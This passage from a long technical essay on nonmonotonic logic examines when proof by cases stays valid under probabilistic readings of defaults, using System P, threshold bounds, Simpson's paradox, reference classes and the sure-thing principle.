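The failure rate of "A's are typically C" is the share of A's that are not C. On the near-certainty reading, we can make this rate as close to zero as we like.

Every exception in the combined group "A or B" is an exception among the A's, among the B's or among both. The combined group therefore has at most as many exceptions as A and B have between them. It is also at least as large as either, so dividing the exceptions by its size gives no more than dividing A's exceptions by the size of A and B's by the size of B. Hence

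failure rate of "A or B" ≤ failure rate of A + failure rate of B

The argument works for any number of cases. Failure rates of half a per cent in each of two cases, or a tenth of a per cent in each of ten, are enough to bring the combined failure rate down to 1 per cent. Proof by cases is therefore valid on this reading, whether or not the cases overlap.

Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, states the requirement exactly. A rule of inference meets it if, for every target t below 1, there is a level s below 1 such that the conclusion has probability at least t whenever every premise has probability at least s. Ernest Adams proposed a definition of this kind in 1966, and Judea Pearl later developed it with different mathematical tools. The rules that meet the requirement are those of System P, including the Or rule.

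George Boole added up failure rates for ordinary probabilities in 1854, and Adams extended the idea to conditional ones. This additive property separates the rules of System P from the classical principle that one may always add a premise. If 99 per cent of birds fly, adding the premise that the bird is an emu can take the probability of flight from 99 per cent to zero in one step. A rule whose failure rates only add up can't cause such a large drop when its premises are good. Makinson calls the rule for joining two conclusions with "and", which has the same property, "lossy", like the methods that compress digital images. Each use may lose a little probability, but the loss is tolerable if the premises are highly probable and the rule is not used too often.

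Makinson nevertheless thinks the near-certainty reading is too generous, because it also allows any number of conclusions to be joined with "and", which brings back the lottery paradox. Strictly, "ticket 7 will lose" is not a default on this reading, because with a million tickets and a certain winner, the tickets' probabilities of losing cannot all approach 1. But the objection does apply to anyone who treats a high but fixed probability as near certainty, which is usually unavoidable with real data.

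Gilio, Biazzo and colleagues (2002) gave System P a probabilistic interpretation that does not rely on probabilities approaching 1. *Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2013) says that a conclusion follows if it must have probability exactly 1 whenever the premises do. It allows a conditional probability even when the condition has probability zero, so "birds fly" and "emus do not fly" can both have probability 1, provided that a bird has probability zero of being an emu. Proof by cases then holds because two failure rates of zero add up to zero. This is mathematically tidier, but it requires the probability that a bird is an emu to be exactly zero, not just to approach zero.

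### A fixed threshold

Real rules usually have a failure rate that we can measure but not reduce at will. On the threshold reading, "A's are typically C" means that at least a fixed share t of A's, such as 90 per cent, are C.

Proof by cases is safe on this reading if the cases exclude each other. The share of C's in the combined group is then the average of the shares in A and B, weighted by their sizes, so if both shares are at least t, the combined share is too. For example, if at least 90 per cent of emus and at least 90 per cent of ostriches run, then at least 90 per cent of the two kinds together run, however many there are of each.

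If the cases overlap, it helps to count exceptions per success, where a success is a member of the group that is C. Let x be the share of successes in A and y the share in B. For each success, A has (1 − x)/x exceptions. The combined group has at least as many successes as A, so

exceptions in A ≤ (1 − x)/x × successes in "A or B"

and the same holds for B with y in place of x. Adding the two lines gives

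exceptions per success in "A or B" ≤ (1 − x)/x + (1 − y)/y

In a group with r exceptions per success, the share of successes is 1/(1 + r). The share of C's in "A or B" is therefore at least

1 / (1 + (1 − x)/x + (1 − y)/y) = xy / (x + y − xy)

When both shares equal t, this floor is t/(2 − t). For n cases that each have the share t, it is

t / (n − (n − 1)t)

Each of Neufeld and Horton's two classes has two arts students for every three science students, or 2/3 of an exception per success. The combined group can therefore have at most 4/3 exceptions per success, so at least 3/7 of its students must be science students, and exactly 3/7 are.

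For given success rates within the cases, the overall rate is lowest when every success belongs to all the cases and no exception belongs to more than one. Neufeld and Horton arranged their students this way, so no other arrangement of two classes in which 60 per cent study science gives a lower overall rate. The same is true of their larger example, in which 99 science students take all 9,801 classes.

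Gilio (2002), in *Probabilistic reasoning under coherence in System P*, derived exact bounds of this kind for the rules of System P and described the result as a "degradation" of the rules. Ten years later, Makinson gave the simpler lower bound xy and asked whether anyone could improve on it. Gilio's formula already did, because it divides xy by a number that is never more than 1. For the two classes, adding up failure rates guarantees only that 20 per cent of the combined group study science. Makinson's product guarantees 36 per cent, and Gilio's formula guarantees 43 per cent, the most that any formula using only the two shares can guarantee.

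If the two classes shared their two arts students and had three different science students each, six of the eight students in the combined group would study science. That is 75 per cent, the highest share that Gilio and Sanfilippo's upper bound allows. Someone who knows only that 60 per cent of each class study science can therefore conclude that the combined share is between 43 and 75 per cent, but not whether most of the students study science.

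The range of possible probabilities widens as cases are added. Gilio and Sanfilippo give the example of a disease with several symptoms, each of which indicates it with the same high probability. If 95 per cent of the people with each symptom have the disease, then at least 90 per cent of the people with one or both of two symptoms have it. With ten symptoms this lower bound falls to 66 per cent, and with twenty to 49 per cent, while the upper bound rises towards 100 per cent.

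One can also calculate the shares the cases need from the share wanted in the combined group. To guarantee 90 per cent in the combined group, two overlapping cases with equal shares each need about 94.7 per cent. If one case has 99 per cent, the other needs about 90.8 per cent. If one has only 90 per cent, the other must have no exceptions.

### Why both sides are right about the 9,801 classes

Adams and Pearl showed that proof by cases holds for near certainties. Neufeld and Horton concluded that they could build a counterexample for any high probability. Both results are correct, and the floor shows how they fit together. The table gives the lowest possible share of C's in the combined group:

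| Share of C's in each case | 2 cases | 10 cases | 100 cases | 9,801 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 98% | 91% | 50% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 91% | 9% |
| 99.9999% | 99.9998% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99% |

From left to right, the number of cases grows while their quality stays the same, and every row eventually falls towards zero. From top to bottom, the quality improves while the number of cases stays the same, and every column rises towards 100 per cent. The outcome therefore depends on which of the two one fixes first. Compare these statements:

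However many cases there are, the combined share stays above 99 per cent if the share in each case is close enough to 100 per cent.

(b) Some share below 100 per cent is high enough to keep the combined share above 99 per cent, however many cases there are.

Statement (a) is true, and it is the one the near-certainty reading requires, because any particular use of the rule has a fixed number of premises. Neufeld and Horton refute statement (b), but not (a), by choosing the share first and then adding classes until the combined share collapses.

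The exception rates of real-world rules are already fixed, but the number of cases depends on the question. Multiplying the two gives a rough guide to how often a proof by cases can fail. Three alternatives with 1 per cent of exceptions each can produce at most 3 per cent in the combined group, which supports Pearl's view that the counterexamples seldom matter in practice. But a short phrase can stand for many cases. "Has been to the café" means "came on the first day, or the second, or the third" and so on, and people don't count the days when they use the phrase.

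### Which other rules survive a threshold

In *The quantitative/qualitative watershed for rules of uncertain inference* (2007), Hawthorne and Makinson asked which rules of default reasoning remain valid when "typically" means "at least a share t". They studied system O, which James Hawthorne proposed in 1996. It keeps the rules of System P that remain valid under this threshold reading and weakens the rest.

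In O, the Or rule holds only for mutually exclusive cases. The rule for "and" needs a similar restriction. If 90 per cent of A's are C and 90 per cent are D, as few as 80 per cent may be both, so in O one can combine the two conclusions only if one of them has no exceptions among the A's.

Cautious monotony is the rule that someone who concludes both C and D from A should not give up D on learning C. In its usual form, it fails with a 90 per cent threshold. If 90 per cent of A's are C and 90 per cent are D, as few as 80 per cent may be both. Then only 80/90, or about 89 per cent, of the A's that are C are also D. The rule holds under the stronger premise that at least 90 per cent of A's are both C and D. Narrowing the group to the A's that are C then removes only A's that are not both, so at least 90 per cent of those left are D.

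The restricted Or rule can still be used when two cases overlap, because one can split them into parts that exclude each other. "A or B" means the same as "A, or B but not A". If A's are typically C, and B's that are not A are typically C, then things that are A or B are typically C. In the student example, the second premise is about the people in class 2 who do not take class 1. Both of them study arts, so that premise fails. The method also requires a rule about "B but not A", which people who write down defaults seldom supply.

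Hawthorne and Makinson suspected that O contained every rule valid at a threshold, at least among those with finitely many premises and one conclusion. Paris and Simmonds (2009) proved that it doesn't, and that no finite list of such rules is complete, though they found an infinite list that is.

One of the rules missing from O is a kind of proof by cases. If three groups don't overlap, and any two of them together are typically C, then all three together are typically C. For example, a club meets on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and every member comes to exactly two of the three meetings. If at least 90 per cent of the people at each meeting are over sixty, then at least 90 per cent of the members are. Adding up the three attendance lists counts every member twice, which doubles both the number of members over sixty and the total, so the share stays the same.

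The three meetings overlap heavily, but the conclusion is still safe. Overlap causes trouble only when it is uneven, as in the café, where each regular appears 9,801 times in the daily lists and each stranger appears once.

Threshold reasoning also permits the opposite inference. If two cases exclude each other and the combined group is typically C, then at least one of the cases is typically C, since an average can't exceed all the numbers it averages. This rule, negation rationality, does not follow from system O. When the cases may overlap, the corresponding principle is disjunctive rationality, which fails at a threshold. The reasoning about Matt's broken arm also violated it. In the example of the two classes that share their arts students, 75 per cent of the combined group study science but only 60 per cent of each class do. At a threshold of 70 per cent, the combined group is typically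 science students, but neither class is.

### Favouring

Neufeld and Horton take "A favours C" to mean that C is more probable given A than in the whole population. Their paper contains two propositions about when "A or B" also favours C.

Proposition 1 covers cases that exclude each other. If A and B both favour C, and nothing is both A and B, then "A or B" favours C. The proof uses the fact that favouring works in both directions, so that A and B are each more common among C's than in the population:

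p(A or B | C) = p(A | C) + p(B | C) > p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B)

The equals signs hold because A and B do not overlap. So "A or B" is more common among C's than in the population, and therefore favours C. Neufeld and Horton point out that Poole's emus and ostriches are an example of this, which is why they could agree with him about Polly while rejecting the general rule.

Proposition 2 doesn't require the cases to exclude each other, but its conclusion is weaker. If A and B both favour C, then "A and B" favours C or "A or B" does. The counting argument in the previous section proves this. Proof by cases can therefore fail on this reading only when the overlap has an unusually high share of C's. Those C's raise the share in both A and B but count only once in the combined group. When nothing is both A and B, the overlap can't favour anything, so Proposition 1 follows from Proposition 2.

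When favouring fails for two overlapping cases, the floor for thresholds still limits how low the share of C's in the combined group can be. Let p be the share of C's in the whole population. Each case has a share above p, so the combined group must have a share above p/(2 − p). This floor is one third if half the population is C, and roughly half of p if C is rare.

An example can come close to this limit. Suppose a university offers two classes. One hundred science students take both, 99 arts students take only the first, another 99 arts students take only the second, and 98 science students take neither. The university then has 198 science students and 198 arts students. Science students make up 50.3 per cent of each class, a slight majority, but only 100 of the 298 students who take at least one class, or 33.6 per cent.

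### Comparisons within each case

All these readings measure every case against the same standard: a probability near 1, the threshold t, or the share in the whole population. A comparison within each case has no common standard. Let X be a group, such as women or treated patients, and let A and B be cases that exclude each other and together cover everybody. Favouring requires

p(C | A) > p(C) and p(C | B) > p(C)

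whereas a comparison within each case requires

p(C | X and A) > p(C | A) and p(C | X and B) > p(C | B)

The right-hand sides of the second line differ. Someone reasoning by cases wants to conclude that p(C | X) > p(C), but the two overall rates can weight the cases differently, so a Simpson reversal is possible even when the cases don't overlap.

Ordinary language hides the difference. "Women who applied to department F did well" has two meanings:

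(a) Women who applied to F were more likely to get in than applicants in general.

(b) Among people who applied to F, women were more likely to get in.

We can call (a) the conjunctive reading, because it combines being a woman with applying to F and compares the people who fit both descriptions with everybody. Then (b) is the suppositional reading, because it supposes that the person applied to F and compares women with everybody who applied there. Proof by cases is safe on the conjunctive reading, by Proposition 1. "A woman who applied to A" and "a woman who applied to B" exclude each other, and if each description favours admission, so does being a woman.

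At Berkeley, four departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Together they accepted 1,286 of their 3,024 applicants, or 43 per cent. Departments A (82 per cent) and B (68 per cent) admitted women at a higher rate than that, but D (35 per cent) and F (7 per cent) admitted them at a lower rate. The suppositional premise is true of all four departments, but the conjunctive premise is true only of A and B, so the admissions figures do not conflict with Proposition 1.

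A comparison can also go wrong much more badly than a threshold. Suppose that a treatment helps both men and women, as follows:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 of 10 recover (100%) | 980 of 990 recover (99%) |
| Women | 10 of 990 recover (1%) | 0 of 10 recover (0%) |
| All patients | 20 of 1,000 recover (2%) | 980 of 1,000 recover (98%) |

The treatment adds about one percentage point to the recovery rate of each sex, yet the overall recovery rate is 96 points lower for treated patients than for untreated ones. With two threshold rules at 99 per cent, the combined share can't fall below 98. The treatment example also has two cases, and they exclude each other, but the gap between the overall recovery rates is almost as wide as it could be.

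Two conditions do make comparisons safe. One is that the subgroups have the same mix in both of the groups being compared, as in a balanced trial. The other is a large enough advantage. If the treatment raises the recovery rate by at least d in every subgroup, then every treated subgroup has a rate of at least d, and every untreated one a rate of at most 1 − d. An overall rate must lie within the range of the rates it averages, so the treated patients' overall lead is at least

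d − (1 − d) = 2d − 1

If one option's success rate is more than 50 percentage points higher than another's in every subgroup, it is also higher overall, however the cases are distributed among the subgroups. Few treatments have an advantage that large, and the differences between men's and women's admission rates at Berkeley were at most 20 points.

### The four readings compared

In the table, n is the number of cases and p is the share of C's in the whole population.

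| What each case must satisfy | Cases that exclude each other | Cases that overlap | Worst result for the combined group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near certainty: C's share can be as close to 1 as one likes | Safe | Safe for any fixed number of cases | Failure rate equal to the sum of the failure rates, at most |
| Threshold: C's share is at least t | Safe | Can fail | C's share falls to t/(n − (n − 1)t) |
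| Favouring: C's share is above p | Safe | Can fail; with two cases, only if "A and B" favours C | C's share falls almost to p/(n − (n − 1)p) |
| Comparison: X does better than its rival within the case | Can fail | Can fail | X falls behind by almost 100 percentage points |

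## The conflict between proof by cases and specificity

Neufeld and Horton's student example raises a further problem for a reasoner who also relies on specificity. In their acknowledgements, Neufeld and Horton credit this observation to Ronald Loui's University of Rochester thesis, *Theory and Computation of Uncertain Inference and Decision* (1987). They say only that Loui found proof by cases to be "at odds with" specificity, and do not give his argument. The thesis abstract does not mention the point. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction based on the student example, and Loui may have put it differently.

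### Three rules about two classes

Consider these rules:

Students in class 1 are typically science students (the class 1 rule)

Students in class 2 are typically science students (the class 2 rule)

Students in class 1 or class 2 are typically arts students (the combined rule)

All of them are true of the eight students if "typically" means "in most cases". Suppose we learn only that Kim is in at least one of the classes. The condition of the combined rule matches exactly what we know, so we should conclude that Kim studies arts.

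But we can also reason by cases. If Kim is in class 1, then Kim is also in "class 1 or class 2", so the class 1 rule and the combined rule both apply, and they conflict. Class 1 is the narrower group, so by specificity we conclude that Kim studies science. If Kim is in class 2, the same reasoning leads to the same conclusion. Kim must be in one or the other, so we conclude by cases that Kim studies science.

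This argument is available whenever the combined rule applies, so if we always prefer it, we can never use the combined rule, even though that rule is true. Learning more does not help, because if we find out that Kim is in class 1, the class 1 rule overrides the combined rule directly.

Specificity supports both conclusions. We know that Kim is a student and is in class 1 or class 2. The second group is narrower, so specificity favours the combined rule. The rules for the individual classes take precedence only once we suppose that Kim is in a particular class. Proof by cases then applies their conclusion to Kim, although we do not know which class Kim is in. The same reasoning would lead us to conclude that anyone who has ever visited the café with 99 regulars is probably a regular, even though 99 per cent of its visitors came only once.

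### Four systems and the same rules

Reiter's logic in prerequisite form handles these rules well if we add specificity. When we know only that Kim is in class 1 or class 2, only the combined rule applies, so we conclude "arts". If we learn that Kim is in class 1, the rule for class 1 also applies and conflicts with the combined rule. The class 1 rule is more specific, so we conclude "science".

In consequent form, the facts about Kim are consistent with any two of the three conditionals but not with all of them, so there are three extensions:

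- If we assume both class rules, Kim studies science.
- If we assume the class 1 rule and the combined rule, Kim studies arts and so is not in class 1, which leaves class 2.
- If we assume the class 2 rule and the combined rule, Kim studies arts and is in class 1 only.

Poole's test for specificity does not decide between science and arts here. The explanation that Kim studies science needs both class rules. Together, these rules cover everyone in at least one class, the same group that the combined rule covers. If we know that Kim is in class 1, there are two extensions, and specificity selects science.

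System P uses its Or rule to derive "students in class 1 or class 2 are typically science students" from the two class rules. Together with the combined rule, this implies that these students are typically both science students and arts students, which is impossible. In the models of Kraus and colleagues, all three rules can hold only if nobody is in either class. System P therefore gives no useful answer about Kim, even if we know that Kim is in class 1.

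Neufeld and Poole designed their inference graphs to avoid such conflicts. A graph has nodes, such as "bird" and "flies", joined by links. A single arrow from "bird" to "flies" means that being a bird makes flying more probable, and a double arrow means that it makes flying certain. Two other kinds of link have the same meanings for the negation, for example that being an emu makes not flying more probable.

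The missing links also matter, because once we know whether the things that point directly to a node are true, anything further back makes no difference to it. This lets the system chain links together without numbers. For example, birds are more likely than other things to have feathers and to fly. If feathers make no difference to flight once we know whether an animal is a bird, then learning that an animal has feathers raises the probability that it flies, though by less than learning that it is a bird would.

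An inference graph can contain all three rules about the students and handles specificity without a special principle. Everyone in class 1 is in "class 1 or class 2", so learning both facts about Kim is the same as learning that Kim is in class 1, which raises the probability of science.

However, a conclusion that the graph favours can still be improbable. Suppose 90% of the university's students studied science, but only 80% of the combined group did. Being in the combined group would then favour arts, but Kim would still probably study science.

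| System | We know that Kim is in class 1 or class 2 | We know that Kim is in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite form with specificity | Arts | Science |
| Consequent form with specificity | Three extensions, one with science and two with arts | Science |
| System P | The rules contradict one another | The rules contradict one another |
| Inference graph | Arts becomes more probable | Science becomes more probable |

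Loui had himself published a default system that avoids the conflict, in *A Presumptive System of Defeasible Inference* (1986). The user has to supply every default, and the system never derives one default from others. It applies a default only when its condition follows from what is known, so it would use only the combined rule for Kim.

The system also ranks conflicting arguments, and an argument that uses more of the evidence beats one that uses less. In one example, Amy is a new-waver and a college student. New-wavers are typically counter-cultural, but new-wavers who are college students are typically fashionable, and fashionable people are typically not counter-cultural. The system concludes that Amy is not counter-cultural, because the longer argument uses both facts about her.

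### Why it is hard to give up specificity

Poole objected to resolving the conflict by dropping specificity, because this would make the rule that emus do not fly useless. The same objection applies to letting proof by cases always defeat the combined rule, because people who state a default presumably want to use it.

One of Poole's examples contains a similar conflict. Suppose that things that look like emus are typically emus, and that Polly looks like one. We should conclude that Polly is an emu. But many default systems also support an argument by cases that an arbitrary individual is not an emu. This argument applies to Polly too, so the rule about looking like an emu is useless unless the system prefers it to the argument by cases.

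Poole considered letting users rank the rules themselves, and found that a fixed ranking can have odd effects. Suppose that Canadians typically speak English natively, but people from Quebec typically do not. People in Quebec are typically from there, people who say they are "au Québec" are typically in Quebec, and when Fred reports that someone said this, they typically did. To ever use these rules about Quebec, we must rank each of them above the rule that Canadians speak English.

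Now suppose we know that Mary is a Canadian who is in Quebec but not from there. Fred reports that Mary said "au Québec", which no native English speaker would have said. Because the rule about Fred ranks above the rule about Canadians, we have to conclude that Mary is not a native English speaker. But Fred's reliability has nothing to do with how many Canadians speak English, and the only reason to rank one rule above the other was to make the rules about Quebec work.

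Poole therefore wanted systems to find the more specific rule automatically, and argued that this requires two kinds of knowledge. Background knowledge is what the person writing the rules took into account, such as that all emus are birds. Contingent knowledge is what we have learned about the particular case, such as that Edna is an emu.

Specificity can't work without this distinction. If Edna is an emu and all emus are birds, she should not fly. If instead Edna is a bird and all birds are emus, the bird rule is the more specific one and she should fly. In both cases, we know that Edna is an emu and a bird. The cases differ in which statement is general background and which is a fact about Edna.

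Whether a statement is background depends on how someone built the system. In an example that Poole adapted from Hector Geffner, professors are typically not outdoorsy, and people who live in Vancouver typically are. A user reports that Alan is a professor and that all the professors in question live in Vancouver. If whoever wrote the rules did not know where the professors lived, the two rules conflict and we should conclude nothing about whether Alan is outdoorsy. If the writer did know, the rule about professors already takes living in Vancouver into account, and we should conclude that Alan is not outdoorsy.

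In the student example, members of class 1 belong to the combined group by logic, so this is always background knowledge. "Kim is in class 1" would be contingent knowledge, which we do not have. Proof by cases treats this supposition as if we had learned it, so the class 1 rule can override the combined rule.

### The lottery paradox and Poole's theorem

A related difficulty, Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, arises when we join conclusions with "and". If we accept any statement with a probability above 99 per cent, then in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets we accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Joining these conclusions gives "all the tickets will lose", although we know one will win. Raising the threshold does not help, because a larger lottery creates the same problem.

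*Real Rules of Inference* (Loui 1986) surveys how philosophers had responded to the lottery paradox. Kyburg still accepts that each ticket will lose but restricts the use of "and". Joining two accepted statements is often safe, but the risk increases with the number of statements. Keith Lehrer instead proposed a rule under which we accept nothing about which tickets will lose. Isaac Levi's rule also takes account of how informative a statement is, and under it we usually accept only that one of the tickets will win.

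Poole showed that the paradox affects default reasoning even without numbers. No default system can have all of these properties:

- One-step defaults (Poole's minimum requirement): we use a default when its condition is all we know about something.
- Conjunction: if we conclude two things, we conclude both together.
- Free expression: we can state facts containing "or", and can add any default that the facts do not directly contradict.
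- Consistency: we never conclude something that we know to be false.

To prove this, suppose that p's typically have each of several properties, but we know that nothing has all of them. This happens in the canary example when every kind of bird is unusual in some way. Given only that Tweety is a bird, we conclude by one-step defaults that she has each property. By conjunction, we conclude that she has all of them, which is false.

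Every system must therefore lack at least one of these properties. Systems that accept only what is true in every extension give up one-step defaults. Poole's example is the presumption of innocence. If we know that somebody committed a crime, such a system will not conclude that Judge Jones is innocent, since the judge might be the culprit. It concludes only that Judge Jones and Jack the Ripper are not both guilty.

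Many systems based on probability, including Neufeld and Poole's, give up conjunction. Some simple systems for reasoning about classes can't state facts containing "or". The near-certainty reading does not allow the defaults in the proof together, because no probabilities can make them all nearly certain. Poole knew of no default system that gave up consistency. He thought that under one-step defaults, a system should be able to conclude each thing about Tweety without concluding all of them at once.

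The conflict over Kim has the same form, with proof by cases in place of conjunction. By one-step defaults, we conclude "science" if "class 1" is all we know, and also if "class 2" is all we know. By proof by cases, we then conclude "science" if "class 1 or class 2" is all we know. But in that same case, the combined rule and one-step defaults give "arts". A consistent system therefore cannot have one-step defaults, proof by cases and the freedom to state all three rules. One-step defaults fail in consequent form when it does not choose among the extensions. Proof by cases fails in Reiter's prerequisite form, and System P does not allow all three rules to be stated together.

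Later authors tried to treat the lottery paradox separately from other conflicts. John Pollock's earlier theory had a principle of "collective defeat", by which defaults that cannot all be right defeat one another. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) identified cases that existing theories, including his own, tended to handle incorrectly, and proposed a way to distinguish cases with the structure of the lottery paradox from others.

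### The narrowest class with adequate statistics

Philosophers of probability had dealt with a similar choice before default logic existed. Hans Reichenbach held that to find the probability of a single event, one should use the narrowest class that contains the event (a "reference class") and for which adequate statistics are available. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013), a paper from the 1980s that went online much later, illustrates this with a New York Mets home game in which Dwight Gooden is pitching and Keith Hernandez is batting. We know how often the Mets win at home, and how often they win at home when Gooden pitches, but we have no figures for games with Hernandez, so we should use the figure for home games that Gooden pitches.

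The requirement of adequate statistics is essential because the narrowest class contains only the game in question, and we have no statistics for it until the game is over.

Kyburg made the rule more precise by giving each class a range instead of a single figure. When two ranges conflict, we use the narrower class. But when the narrower class's range contains the wider class's range, the two do not conflict, and we use the wider class because its range is more exact. Suppose the Mets win between 30 and 50 per cent of their home games, and that for home games with both players the figure could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. We use the range for home games, because the range for the narrower class excludes no possibility.

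To apply this to Kim, we consider only classes to which we know Kim belongs. We don't know whether Kim is in class 1 or class 2, so we cannot use the separate figures for those classes to reason by cases. If we know that 3/7 of the combined group study science, we use that figure and conclude that Kim probably studies arts.

Now suppose we know only that 60 per cent of each class and 50 per cent of all students study science. If the classes may overlap, the share in the combined group could be anything from 43 to 75 per cent. This range contains 50 per cent, so by Kyburg's rule we use the figure for all students, and the probability that Kim studies science is one half. If we also know that nobody takes both classes, the share in the combined group must be 60 per cent, so we use that figure. Kyburg's approach thus allows us to reason by cases to calculate a statistic for the combined group,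 but not to ignore one we already have.

Choosing is harder when a student is in both classes, neither class is narrower than the other, and we have no figures for students who take both. Loui describes how Kyburg's system provides a substitute for the missing figures. Suppose 60 per cent of one class and 80 per cent of the other study science. We pick one student at random from each class and keep only the pairs in which both or neither study science. Both do in 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of all pairs, and neither does in 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so both study science in 0.48/0.56, or about 86 per cent, of the pairs we keep. This result depends on what Loui calls "a kind of independence assumption", and figures for students who take both classes could override it.

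However, not every combination of classes should count as a reference class. In *Real Rules of Inference*, Loui imagines records that place something in two mutually exclusive classes. If a property is equally common in both, we can still use that frequency, even though the records contradict each other. If we removed the contradiction by recording only that the thing belongs to one class or the other, we could no longer use the frequency, because the combined class might not be a reference class. This is stricter than the arithmetic requires, since a property that is equally common in two separate classes is just as common in the combined class.

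Reichenbach's advice is also difficult to apply. Kyburg (2022), in *The Reference Class*, first published in 1983, admits that with his earlier system "it was hard to be sure" that one had found the right class, and offers a more structured way to choose. Neufeld and Poole mention that some Bayesians prefer to combine data from several subclasses instead of using a single class. If a class has only five students, for example, we might adjust its figure towards that of the whole university.

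### Which principle should yield

Before choosing between the principles, we should check whether the rules can all be true. Suppose that "typically" means "in at least 90 per cent of cases". Each class can then have at most one arts student for every nine science students, so n classes together can have at most n/9 arts students for every science student. But the combined rule requires at least nine. So n must be at least 81. In general, for a threshold t above one half, all the rules can be true only if

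n ≥ (t / (1 − t))²

The rules can all be true at a threshold of 95 per cent only if there are at least 361 classes, and at 99 per cent only if there are at least 9,801, the number in the larger student example. With only two classes, the rules can all be true only up to a threshold of about 59 per cent. If the classes do not overlap, the rules can't all be true at any threshold above one half, however many classes there are.

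If someone tells us that 90 per cent of each of two classes study science and 90 per cent of the combined group study arts, at least one of the figures is wrong. System P is right to reject these rules, and the remedy is to correct them rather than choose between proof by cases and specificity.

If the rules can all be true and good evidence supports the combined rule, it should override proof by cases. The combined rule describes exactly the people Kim might be, whereas the class rules double-count the science students who take both classes. Poole suggested comparing the arguments for and against a conclusion and preferring the more direct one. Here the combined rule gives an answer in one step, while the argument by cases needs two suppositions and a choice between rules within each.

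If there is no rule about the combined group, proof by cases has nothing to override. It is then a reasonable way to draw a conclusion when there are few cases with few exceptions, or when the cases exclude each other. For example, if we know that Polly is an emu or an ostrich, we can conclude that she runs, and withdraw the conclusion if we later learn of a conflicting rule about emus and ostriches together.

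Specificity normally takes priority over proof by cases, but the quality of the evidence can reverse that order. Suppose the combined rule comes from a sample of seven students, while the class rules come from thousands of students in previous years. The limits that the class rules set on the combined share may then be more reliable than the combined rule itself. In that case specificity gives way because the sample behind the combined rule is too small, which is also why we do not use the record of a single baseball game.

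The order also depends on how we met Kim. If we met Kim by walking into an unmarked classroom, the argument by cases gives the right answer and the combined rule gives the wrong one.

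## Choosing which grouping to rely on when acting

Guessing what Kim studies doesn't change what Kim studies, but a medical treatment is chosen to change what happens to the patient. The figures that best predict a patient's outcome can therefore be the wrong ones for choosing the treatment.

### Predicting and choosing

Half of Simpson's 40 treated patients survived, and so did half of the 12 untreated ones. If we know only that a patient was treated, we should put the chance of survival at 50 per cent. If we also know that the patient was a man, we should put it at 62 per cent. A prediction about an individual should use the rate in the narrowest class the individual is known to belong to, provided that class is large enough for its rate to be reliable.

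The treatment is a possible cause of survival, but it is also a clue to the patient's sex, and the clerk is right to use that clue. Women survived less often than men and were over-represented among the treated. Learning that a patient was treated therefore makes it more likely that the patient is a woman, which lowers the estimated chance of survival by as much as the benefit of the treatment raises it.

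A doctor deciding whether to treat a new patient should ignore any correlation between treatment and sex, because giving the treatment will not make the patient any more likely to be a woman. Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing that someone was treated from treating them. The expression p(survive | treated) is the share of treated people who survive, while p(survive | do(treat)) is the probability of survival if someone intervenes to give the treatment. Memetea (2015), in *Simpson's paradox in epistemology and decision theory*, proposed the same division of evidence, into causal and "news-value" kinds.

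### Patients and plants

*The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1981) uses the same figures in two examples. In the first, 80 patients either receive a treatment or do not, and the table gives the number who recover. In the second, a farmer grows white and black varieties of a plant, and the table gives the number with a high yield.

| | Treated patients, or white plants | Untreated patients, or black plants |
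|---|---|---|
| Men, or tall plants | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women, or short plants | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The doctor should not use the treatment. Both men and women recovered less often with it. The overall recovery rate is higher with it only because men, who recover more often anyway, made up three-quarters of the treated group and one-quarter of the untreated group.

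The farmer should plant the white variety, although it does worse among tall plants and among short ones. Tall plants yield more, and three-quarters of the white plants grew tall, against one-quarter of the black plants. This extra height is a benefit of planting the white variety, and the farmer can choose the seed but not the height. Since the numbers are the same in both stories, one can't work out from them alone that the doctor should use the separate rows and the farmer should use the total.

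### The sure-thing principle

Proof by cases has a counterpart for preferences, which the statistician L. J. Savage called the sure-thing principle in 1954. Savage imagined a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat was going to win, and he would buy if he knew that the Republican was. He therefore decides to buy without knowing who will win:

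If the Democrat wins, buying is better

If the Republican wins, buying is better

One or the other will win

therefore buying is better

Blyth's 1972 counterexample uses Simpson's paradox and can be restated with the 80 patients. A gambler chooses between two bets. In the "treated" bet, the gambler draws files at random until one belongs to a treated patient, and wins a dollar if that patient recovered. The "untreated" bet works the same way with untreated patients. If the gambler knew that the file would be a man's, the untreated bet would be better, winning 70 per cent of the time against 60. It would also be better if the gambler knew that the file would be a woman's, winning 30 per cent of the time against 20. But a gambler who doesn't know the patient's sex should take the treated bet, which wins 50 per cent of the time against 40 for the untreated bet.

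In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, a short 2016 history of the idea, Pearl reports Blyth's recollection that Savage was at first concerned but later denied that the game was a counterexample. Pearl thinks it is one, at least to the principle in its everyday wording. Savage's formal axiom does not mention what a person knows, because Savage did not want to assume the laws of probability that the axioms were supposed to justify.

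The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a simpler counterexample in 1982 that needs no reversal. Suppose the election is for mayor, and buying the property beforehand would help the Democrat, whom the businessman expects to be a disaster for the city. Suppose also that the property is worth 10 to him whoever wins, that a Democratic victory is worth −100 to him, and that buying before the election raises the Democrat's chance from 40 to 60 per cent. If he buys after the election, he is 10 better off whoever won. Before the election, the expected value of buying is 10 − 60 = −50, compared with −40 for not buying, so he should wait.

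Jeffrey responded by restricting the principle to cases in which the choice of act does not tend to bring about one state or another and the states are statistically independent of the acts. Pearl calls this "overkill". In the table of patients, sex and treatment are strongly associated because men were more likely to get the treatment, yet treating someone does not change that person's sex. One could answer that Jeffrey's condition concerns the beliefs of the person deciding, and that a doctor may well regard the decision as independent of a new patient's sex. But the condition does not help us learn from records in which patients chose for themselves whether to be treated.

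Pearl's causal version requires only that the act should not influence the event. Let f and g be two acts and B an event that is equally probable whichever of them one performs:

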